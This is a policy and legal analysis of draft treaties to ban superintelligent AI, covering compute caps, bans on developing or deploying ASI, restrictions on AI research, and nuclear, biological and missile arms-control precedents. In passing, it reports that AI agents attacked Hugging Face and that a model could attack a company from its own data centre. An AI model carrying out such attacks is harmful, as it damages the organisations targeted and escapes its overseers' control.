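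Miotti has proposed both extremes, with a cap of 10²⁴ in the 2023 draft and 10²⁷ two years later in *A Narrow Path*. The choice depends partly on how much risk to accept when nobody knows how much computation an ASI would take. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and deliberately sets its cap below the computation used for 2025 models, even though it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap of 10²⁷ would allow nearly all of those models and begin to restrict development at about the next generation.

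The higher caps are less permissive than they look, because those proposals also require a license for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at the rate used above. A cluster at that limit would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives governments time to find an illegal run. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow a run of that size in about four months.

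Enforcement also favours a higher cap. The next table applies the same assumptions as before to larger clusters.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators can find most data centres of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, but would need decades to exceed a cap of 10²⁷. MIRI admits that even its limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring. That choice is defensible only if dangerous systems might need as little as 10²⁴ FLOP. If they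 need 10²⁷, the lower cap forbids many useful models and gives inspectors far more to search for without preventing an ASI.

Existing law offers little precedent for such a low threshold. A reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 covers frontier models from 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers at those levels but do not ban training. MIRI agreed with the reader that political feasibility had probably determined those thresholds, and said its own analysis had focused on safety.

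### Gains that a training cap can miss

Training computation has tracked ability only loosely in recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less of it than the older GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer had. Part of that improvement comes from the computation used to run the finished model, called inference, which a training cap does not count.

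The MIRI draft addresses the point about post-training fairly well. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so a developer cannot escape scrutiny by moving computation into these later stages. The definition is less clear about synthetic data. A developer could use one model to generate millions of worked examples and then train another on them, and Article II does not specify whether the computation used to generate the examples counts.

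Inference is a harder problem. A developer could train a model within the cap and then make it more capable by running it longer or running many copies together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of inference might require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If a small cluster were enough, governments would have to monitor how people use finished models, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training. Scher and colleagues concede that reasoning models may be an early sign of a shift away from large training runs. They think their agreement would probably be enough if states adopted it soon, but might not be if states waited.

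Both drafts describe computation as a stand-in for ability. Scher and colleagues call it "an available proxy", and Miotti's draft describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and says they will need to fall as algorithms and prompting techniques improve. Miotti's draft also lets each state add its own criteria, such as benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

The cap can be useful without ranking models accurately. If it catches a harmless weather model, the technical body can grant an exception. The error that matters is missing a dangerous model that stays below the cap. With GPT-5 and the reasoning models, developers gained a lot of ability without a matching increase in training computation. This does not prove that a dangerous model has stayed below the cap, but it is a good reason to leave a wide margin.

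### Caps in older treaties

Arms control treaties have often used numerical caps. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues say this at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and they hope a cap on training would do the same for more capable AI. A 150-kiloton test is equally powerful in any decade because kilotons measure the force of the explosion. FLOP, however, measure the computation used to train a model, and developers get more capability from the same amount every year.

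The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent for setting a cap below what states already have. It limited the displacement of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest class, which it listed by name. The 1991 START treaty similarly required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show that states can agree to a measure, not that it will work for AI.

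Unlike the naval treaty, the MIRI draft lets states keep models that already exceed its cap. A rival can check whether a battleship still exists, but Barnett calls verifying that an AI model has been deleted an unsolved problem, since developers routinely make many copies during training. The draft can only restrict further training of those models, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. The longer states wait to adopt such a cap, the more capable the models they keep will be.

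## Which acts are forbidden, and where research becomes development

The scope of a ban also depends on its verbs. A treaty that only forbids states to deploy a superintelligence lets them build one and keep it in a laboratory. One that forbids them to develop a superintelligence may still allow them to study how to build it. The drafts and the older treaties use different verbs, so the same project would violate some of them much earlier than others.

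### The verbs of Article I

Article I of the MIRI draft exists in two versions. The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides that each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI. The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues uses "does not" instead of "shall not", and "prohibits and prevents" instead of "shall prohibit and prevent".

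English-language treaties usually create duties with "shall", while "does not develop" sounds like a description of the parties' behavior. A court would very probably treat both as binding, because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in the light of its purpose. But the November version keeps "shall" elsewhere, for example in the duty to report training runs, so a government's lawyers could argue that the drafters meant Article I to be weaker. "Undertakes not to", the phrase in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would rule out that argument.

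A state has the same duties under either wording. It must keep its own agencies from developing or deploying ASI, and prohibit and prevent development by anyone else within its borders and jurisdiction. It must not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". It must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against development in states outside the treaty.

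The list of forbidden acts does not include research, although a later article restricts some of it. Research means finding things out, such as whether tiny models learn faster with a new training method. Development means turning such findings into a working system. In AI, the same people often do both on the same chips, and even a small experiment with a training method produces a trained model.

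Under the words "seek to develop", a defence ministry that hires a team and orders chips for an ASI project has broken the promise before it trains anything, even if the project could never have worked. Other parties would have to prove what the ministry was aiming at. The deeming clause removes that difficulty for training runs above the cap.

Testing and production matter more for weapons than for software. An army has to test a missile before relying on it, and a factory then has to build hundreds, whereas anyone who has a finished model's weights can copy them. A ban on testing AI models could do harm, because evaluators test models to find out whether they are dangerous. The MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations.

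The lack of a ban on possession is a more serious gap. If a state's spies steal the weights of an ASI that someone else trained, the state has not developed the system, and until it runs the system it has not deployed it either. Its rivals could say it was seeking to deploy one, but they would again have to prove its aim. The Biological Weapons Convention's words "acquire or retain" would cover the theft itself.

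"Deploy" is vague for a different reason. Article II of the November version defines twenty terms, but not "develop" or "deploy". A company that sells access to a model has clearly deployed it, but one that runs the model only for its own staff might say that it has not. Models used only internally can still do harm. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had never released. The UK bill also forbids anyone to operate an ASI, so it covers internal use whether or not that counts as deployment.

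In older treaties, states promise not to assist prohibited activities. Article I instead requires them to assist in prevention, because Scher and colleagues consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping others too weak for a technology that nobody can be allowed to build even once. However, they left out an express ban on helping others develop ASI. A party that trained a non-party's engineers would probably be engaging in activities that materially advance toward ASI, and the draft separately restricts chip exports, but an express ban would be clearer. A state can also satisfy the duty to assist merely by not obstructing prevention efforts.

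"Permit" and "prevent" cover what a state lets others do. A state permits work that it knows about and tolerates. A duty to prevent such work goes further, but it may not require the state to succeed. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and that a state does not break the duty merely because genocide occurs. If judges read Article I the same way, Canada would not be in breach merely because its police had failed to find a well-hidden laboratory in Toronto.

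The clause on prevention has two further weaknesses. It covers "all such development" but omits deployment, so it does not clearly oblige a state to stop a private company from running an ASI obtained abroad. Its geographical reach is also less certain than that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which applies to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control "anywhere". Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reads that word as covering multinational companies operating in non-party states if they remain under a party's jurisdiction or control. Article I refers only to a party's "borders and jurisdictions", so its coverage of an overseas subsidiary is more open to dispute.

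The table compares the promises in Article I with those in three older treaties.

| Act | MIRI draft, Article I | Biological Weapons Convention | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (space-based and mobile systems) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (states without nuclear weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Develop | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only where it amounts to manufacture |
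| Seek | Forbidden | Not named | Not named | Forbidden to seek help with manufacture |
| Test | Not named | Not named | Forbidden | Not named |
| Produce | Not named | Forbidden | Not named | Forbidden |
| Acquire or possess | Not named | Forbidden | Not named | Forbidden to acquire |
| Deploy | Forbidden | Not named | Forbidden | Not named |
| Assist others | No express ban | Forbidden | Forbidden to transfer systems | Express ban covers only nuclear-weapon states |
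| Permit | Forbidden | Must prohibit and prevent | Not named | Not named |

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention omits research

The first draft of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Britain presented in Geneva on 10 July 1969, would have forbidden states to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of biological agents for hostile purposes, but it did not separately ban development. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the draft in full. The convention that opened for signature in 1972 instead forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such agents, and does not mention research. The final wording comes from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament.

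Goldblat suggests that negotiators left research out because they could not easily separate its peaceful and military forms. A study of how a microbe infects the lungs may help someone make a vaccine, a detector or a weapon. Goldblat also finds the line between research and development hard to draw in biology, because a state can develop a warfare agent in a research laboratory and then produce it quickly.

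The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried out President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, had already confined the American programme to defence. It still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of agents where necessary to work out what defences were needed. It also endorsed the principles of the British draft but postponed a decision on the draft's specific provisions. If the British clause had survived, the Americans might have had to show that each study of offensive aspects was not "aimed at production".

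The same difficulty arose in 1949, when the American military government in Germany prohibited fundamental research "wholly or primarily of a military nature". Samuel Allison, a physicist who had directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, doubted that even a board of scientists could help a governor apply that rule. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, tells this story but thinks scientists exaggerated the problem, sometimes to avoid responsibility for their work. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, for example, correctly guessed the direction of Germany's secret wartime atomic research from German scientists' published papers.

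One of Leitenberg's own examples shows why a treaty would struggle to use such guesses. In 1968 the biochemist Ernst Chain defended university research funded by Porton, the British biological defence laboratory. He described the projects, which included work on the structure of the poison ricin, as fundamental science with little or no connection to warfare. Leitenberg replied that the ricin work was both sound basic science and genuine weapons research, because chemists need to know a toxin's structure before they can synthesise it. On this view, an inspector can classify research accurately only by assuming something about the government's intention, which is what the inspector is trying to find out.

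In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed American projects that show what the gap can allow. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. A CIA contractor reconstructed and tested a Soviet bomblet for spreading biological agents. A Pentagon agency worked on a mock weapons factory to find out whether someone could mass-produce an anthrax substitute with ordinary commercial equipment.

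The Bush administration called all three projects lawful because their purpose was defensive. Tucker writes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that some legal scholars disagreed about the bomblet. The convention allows agents and toxins for peaceful or protective purposes, but its ban on delivery devices has no matching exception. That ban covers devices "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, so the bomblet's legality depends on whether the relevant design is the Soviet original or the American copy. Washington had earlier read "designed" fairly strictly. When Switzerland claimed the right to decide for itself which devices were covered, the United States objected that the ban applied to anything whose design showed that it could have no other use. Goldblat thinks few devices would meet that test, but a bomblet made for spreading germs is a good candidate.

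Tucker adds that the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had secretly done the same work. Governments find it hard to judge a rival's intentions, so they tend to respond to its capabilities. An AI treaty that did not cover research would create the same suspicion. If a national institute trained a model to break into networks so that engineers could learn to stop it, a rival government would see a team acquiring the skills to build a dangerous system.

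### The dispute over "develop" in the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In Article V, the two states agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. The treaty did not restrict research, and the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* lists laboratory testing of any type of missile defence as permitted.

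Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators in 1972 that development began, and the ban applied, once a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. He gave verification as an important reason, since satellites and other remote sensors could not show what happened inside a laboratory. He added that the Soviet delegation understood the word in the same way. The definition therefore depended on what the other side could see, and it left years of serious engineering outside the ban. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which supported missile defence, accepted a version of this definition. It argued that development required testing, so earlier work was still research.

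The dispute began after March 1983, when President Reagan called for a national defence against missiles. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative included research on lasers and other weapons that would operate in space. If Article V covered such weapons, the United States could study them in a laboratory but not test them in orbit.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broad reading that would allow the tests. The reading relied on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only these 1972 technologies. A separate agreed statement dealt with systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and restricted only their deployment. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space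 as long as it did not deploy it.

Supporters of the narrow reading replied that "currently" introduced a list of examples, so Article V covered every space-based system, whatever its technology. The agreed statement still served a purpose on this reading, because it stopped the parties from deploying new kinds of fixed land-based systems, which they were allowed to develop and test. The Department of State's account of the treaty fits this reading better. It describes the ban on developing, testing and deploying space-based systems without an exception for new technology, and lists a separate rule on deploying new types of component.

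Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, rejected the broad reading in a report of March 1987, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow one. The administration defended the broad reading in principle but kept to the narrow one in practice. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted the broad reading adopted, reported in *Weighing the Evidence* that the programme consisted mainly of conceptual designs, laboratory tests and field tests of fixed land-based components. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the Americans confined their testing of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

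The words "by any means" in Article I of the MIRI draft would help prevent a similar dispute. Without them, a government might claim that the ban covered only the machine-learning methods of 2025. Smith's boundary is harder to apply to AI. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a large training run, as they do with a field test. But a laser in a laboratory cannot shoot down a missile, while an AI model can attack a company from the data centre where its developers keep it. An AI ban therefore has to apply inside the laboratory, where satellites are of little use, so it needs inspectors.

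### "Manufacture" in the nuclear treaty

States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty doesn't define "manufacture". During the negotiations, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal compared the route to a bomb to a ladder with many rungs, and asked which rung the treaty should block. A state has to master reactors or enrichment, obtain enough material, then design and assemble a device. Much of the early work also serves a civilian power programme.

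William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in July 1968 that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would not count if the state accepted international inspection. Foster added that inspection would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

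Under Foster's test, a weapons project can count as manufacture well before anyone assembles a bomb, but governments may disagree about how early. In 2005 the United States accused Iran of violating Article II. Ten years later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that these had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The agency did not rule on whether the activities amounted to manufacture.

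The test would be weaker for AI because few components have only one use. It is hard to give a plausible civilian purpose for a device that precisely detonates a nuclear core, but a developer could use a cluster of chips or an efficient training algorithm for a medical model, a chatbot or an attempt at ASI, and could plausibly claim a civilian purpose.

The IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol separates research from development in another way. States that accept a protocol based on it must tell the agency about certain nuclear research that they fund, authorise or control, even when it involves no nuclear material. The text defines this research as work "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of listed activities, such as enrichment, reactors and spent fuel reprocessing. It excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with subjects such as medical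 uses of radioisotopes.

This definition depends on the subject of the work and how close it is to a usable process, so an inspector does not have to guess at a scientist's motives. An AI version might cover work on improving a training pipeline for general-purpose models but leave out a mathematical proof about how networks learn. A rough boundary is workable in the nuclear protocol because states only have to declare the work, and a mistake leads to some paperwork or a delayed inspection. If a ban used the same words, a mistake could make an ordinary research project illegal or leave a dangerous one legal. The boundary is also less useful in AI because a programmer can sometimes turn a theoretical idea into working code within days.

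### Intention, recklessness and accident

A state can break a treaty without meaning to, unless the treaty makes intention part of the breach. Drafters often add this requirement with a single word or phrase, such as "aimed at" in the British draft of 1969 or "seek" in Article I. "Develop" is less clear, but in ordinary use it suggests deliberate work towards a result, so a state that produced an ASI while trying to build a better translation system might deny that it had developed one.

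An intention test can cover a secret ASI programme that is still only a budget and a list of names, and it does not cover people who do similar work for harmless reasons. But it is difficult to apply between rivals. Goldblat states that hostile intentions cannot be verified. A government that found a suspicious laboratory would have to rely on documents, defectors or intercepted messages, and might be unwilling to reveal them.

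Recklessness covers more cases. Developers are reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without good reason, for example by doubling the length of a training run after their own tests suggest that the model can nearly automate AI research. The UK bill uses this standard as well as intention. Recklessness still depends on what the developers believed, and many AI developers sincerely think that their systems are safe. If they are wrong, they might create an ASI without being reckless.

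For that reason, drafters who fear an accidental ASI cannot make a ban depend on intent, or even on recklessness. In the MIRI draft, neither the training cap nor the ban on activities that materially advance toward ASI depends on intent. That ban is ambiguous, however, because it covers activities that advance toward ASI "as described in" the agreement. If those words refer to the activities, the ban may add little to the specific limits in later articles. If they refer to ASI, the ban covers any work that brings ASI materially closer, including methods the drafters did not foresee.

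Older treaties could allow for accidents. Engineers cannot predict the exact force of a nuclear test, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year would not count as violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Either side could ask for consultations afterwards. An AI ban could not make a similar allowance, because even one accidental ASI would defeat its purpose. Article I could at least forbid states to "create" an ASI "whether or not intentionally", which would make clear that accidental creation is a violation.

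## Banning the research itself

Research produces better algorithms and data, which make a cap on computation less effective, so Article VIII of the MIRI draft would make some research illegal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without it.

### Why a cap on computation may not be enough

If that erosion continues, home computers will eventually be fast enough to train a dangerous model, even if nobody makes a dramatic discovery. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

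Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they assume. After a similar discovery, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce what previously took 7 × 10²⁴, and inspectors might have little warning. Such discoveries are plausible because today's models need far more data than people do, which suggests that much better learning methods exist.

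A cap might also fail to stop AI that doesn't use machine learning. Some researchers try to copy the wiring of real brains, and others write out explicit rules of reasoning. Scher and colleagues expect that if one of these approaches succeeded, it would need far less computation than current methods, so a cap designed for data centres would not restrict it.

The cap does little to stop research directly, because many experiments are small. Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers produced about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep a cluster twice that size unmonitored. The corresponding total computation was about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that a developer would have to report. Eight H100s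 could complete it in about a day and a half.

However, engineers at AI companies say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Researchers need big training runs to find out which ideas are worth keeping, and the cap would prevent those runs. Scher acknowledges that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation slows frontier research. If it slows research a lot, the cap would already hold back much of the research that Article VIII bans, and a separate ban would add less. The ban is easiest to justify for discoveries that need no large-scale testing.

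### How Article VIII works

The November 2025 version covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine checks on compliance. It calls this restricted research and lists four kinds:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would allow ASI development outside monitored buildings, and training methods designed to evade the caps
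- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The drafters included chips partly because a data centre with more efficient ones uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The two entries on chips have no qualifier such as "significantly", so governments could disagree about them. One government might argue that the list restricts every advance in chip manufacturing. Another could reply that the word "only" in the opening sentence limits the whole list to work that materially advances towards ASI or undermines verification.

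The Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted research activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but the state would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. States would have to stop prohibited research by their own agencies and by anyone else in their jurisdiction. Article VIII does not assign any of the four kinds of restricted research to either class, so a scientist with an idea for a much faster training method could not tell from the text whether pursuing it would be allowed under monitoring or prohibited.

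Under Paragraph 4, parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. For example, if a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, Scher and colleagues want each of the three states to be responsible for preventing its part of the work.

The wording does not clearly cover private teaching and publishing. Paragraph 4 restricts only what the parties themselves do, and the duty in paragraph 3 to stop private people covers only prohibited research. A lecture about a forbidden algorithm is teaching rather than research, so the draft, read literally, would stop a government from giving the lecture but would not clearly require it to stop a private university from doing so. If the draft is meant to cover private teaching and publishing, paragraph 4 should also say that each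 party "prohibits and prevents" them.

The basic difficulty with Article VIII is that it has to describe discoveries nobody has made yet. Article IV avoids this with the AI Technique Whitelist, an official list of the techniques allowed in training runs above 10²² FLOP. A new technique is forbidden in those runs until the technical body approves it, and inspectors check the code before training starts.

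If a secret team found a way to halve the cost of training, it would have to show inspectors the code to use the method in a monitored data centre. The team could still use the method on any hidden chips it had, but Scher considers this kind of check especially valuable because a covert project with a few hidden chips would want to borrow a larger cluster.

The prohibition is weak on techniques applied after training. The commentary says it needs to include algorithms for inference, but the first item on the list refers only to methods "for training". Research into organising a thousand copies of a finished model into an effective team is therefore not clearly on the list, and would be prohibited only if the general wording about advancing towards ASI covered it.

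Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Article II of the November version defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include selecting and generating data. Article VIII does not use that phrase, although the version on the book's website does.

### The broad version and the narrow one

The website's text, *Article VIII*, restricts far more. It covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers all research into "artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning" and any training method optimised for consumer hardware. The November version removed these last two categories and added a paragraph that permits and encourages research on specific applications.

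| Project | Website version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| A method that makes frontier language models 10 per cent cheaper to train | Restricted, because any gain in efficiency counts | Probably unrestricted, because the saving is not dramatic |
| A program that proves theorems using hand-written rules | Restricted, because it is AI without machine learning | Unrestricted unless it would materially advance towards ASI |
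| Software that lets hospitals train small diagnostic models on ordinary PCs | Restricted, because it is optimised for consumer hardware | Probably unrestricted, because it is for a specific application |

The website version is hard to defend in the second case. Computer scientists have written theorem provers since the 1950s, and engineers use them to check chip designs. The Research Controls division could classify such work as controlled, but a state would still have to monitor every logician who wrote a theorem prover.

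The narrow version has the problem in the first case. Twenty-two successive savings of 10 per cent would cut the cost of training about tenfold, though none would be dramatic alone. Much of the gradual progress that Scher and colleagues fear might consist of such steps. A better text would count related improvements together, just as a cumulative total would prevent a developer from splitting up a training run.

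### The British ban on automated research

Section 6 of ControlAI's bill would restrict AI research based more on whether it is automated than on its topic. It would require the Home Secretary to designate "automated AI research and development" as a precursor accelerant, meaning a scientific or technological goal that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. Section 14 would make it an offence to intentionally work towards that goal.

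The bill defines the goal as enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating data and designing specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved these before each important stage.

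Human researchers could therefore legally discover the next Transformer, unless their work fell under another part of the bill, such as the ban on improving precursor skills. Yet the section would cover some work that the November version of Article VIII permits. If an agricultural company let AI agents design and train a model that recognises crop diseases, a prosecutor could charge the company, because the British definition covers research on any AI system, however narrow. Its lawyers might answer that its goal was a crop model, not automated research. Section 7 rules out the similar defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", but it does so for the more general offence of intentionally developing or facilitating ASI.

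The approval rule is also easy to exploit. Under section 5, on precursor skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but section 6 omits those words. A manager who approved a hundred machine-written research plans in one morning would arguably keep the whole programme legal. Adding the words to section 6 would close this loophole.

This part of the bill would affect work that leading companies are already doing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the text that Clark published, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a ban. In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to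 the statement. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors. The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill lists no separate ban on research.

Article VIII has no category for automating AI research, although Scher and colleagues aim to stop progress before AI can do that research. Scher has since suggested rules that would fill the gap, such as limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such rules would also make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main commercial uses.

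Automating AI research would make a research ban harder to enforce, because enforcement relies on expert researchers being scarce. Scher estimates that the people relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to monitor. If AI systems could do the same work, a violator would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Germany and Japan under occupation

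Governments have banned research before. On 29 April 1946, the Allied Control Council, through which the four victorious powers governed Germany, enacted *Control of Scientific Research* (Law No. 25). The law aimed to prohibit research for military purposes and to control it in other fields that might "create a war potential". It banned applied research on anything "wholly or primarily" military and on subjects named in a schedule.

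The law's schedule of banned research began with applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics and aircraft engines. The law also banned research on rocket propulsion, gas turbines and the remote control of aircraft, and it applied to universities as well as the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Applied Science Restricted In Germany* (1946). The Control Council made research institutes register their technical staff with the local military commander. Courts could dissolve an institute that broke the law and, in serious cases, sentence an offender to death.

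The list of subjects made the law easier to apply than a general test of military purpose would have been. A professor could see that work on rocket engines was illegal without guessing at its military uses. Drafters of an AI treaty would find such a list harder to write, because training methods have so many uses.

The Western Allies kept some control after West Germany had its own government. Their Occupation Statute (Federal Register, 1949) reserved powers over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research". In 1954, negotiating as an ally, West Germany promised not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Most of the limits on research, however, disappeared. The occupation ended in 1955, and West Germany soon opened civilian nuclear research centres.

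American officials considered similar controls for Japan. In December 1946 they prepared a proposal to control fundamental research and university teaching in nuclear physics, according to U.S. State Department records. American troops had already destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that physicists used for basic research, and the War Department later admitted that this was a mistake.

Scher and colleagues also cite Project Overcast, which brought German rocket engineers to work for the United States, as a precedent for controlling research. It is a poor model for a worldwide ban because the Americans stopped the engineers from working for a rival but had them continue the same research. An AI treaty that worked this way would move ASI development to the strongest party rather than stop it.

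### Iraq and Iran

The UN Security Council imposed research limits on Iraq after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687 required Iraq to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, or any related "research, development, support or manufacturing facilities". Iraq formally accepted these terms, but it had little choice. Inspectors then discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme. In August 1991 the Council responded with Resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to "halt all nuclear activities of any kind", apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry.

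That second order was a blanket ban, which made it simpler to enforce. It forbade every reactor experiment, so inspectors no longer had to decide which ones were peaceful. No current draft proposes the nearest AI equivalent, a halt to all AI research except a short list of permitted uses.

The ban on Iraq largely worked, but other governments could not be sure it had. In 2004 American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. By then the United States and its allies had invaded, partly because they believed Iraq was hiding nuclear weapons work. The UN Security Council lifted the nuclear restrictions in 2010.

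Iran negotiated its limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, accepting them in return for relief from sanctions. Section T of the deal's first annex banned four kinds of work that could help someone design a bomb. One was "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others involved special detonators, cameras for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could ask a joint commission to approve detonators and cameras for non-nuclear purposes, but the ban on simulations had no exception.

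Section T is the closest of these precedents to Article VIII because it forbids a use of computers that may leave no visible trace. It also does not use the word "research", so a physicist who wrote simulation code would break the rule whether the work was basic science or weapons development.

But the section did not specify how anyone would check compliance. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said the agency had limited tools for verifying compliance with it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's other limits the following year. In October 2025, four months after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran declared the restrictions over. The deal shows that a state under heavy pressure can agree to a ban on computer modelling, but it provides little evidence about whether such a ban works.

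The limits on research in Germany, Iraq and Iran are not precedents for equal powers restricting their own research. Germany and Iraq had lost wars, and Iran was under sanctions. None of them could demand the same limits on the other side. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China each to forbid research in which they lead the world.

### The born secret rule

The United States has restricted nuclear knowledge at home since the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a category called restricted data that included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". Such information is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government, unless officials release it. Lawyers call it "born secret". Because the rule limits communication rather than research, it is a better precedent for Article VIII's restrictions on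 sharing than for its ban on research.

The rule's best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his account. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

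The magazine appealed, but before the court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article that November. No higher court has decided whether the born secret rule is constitutional.

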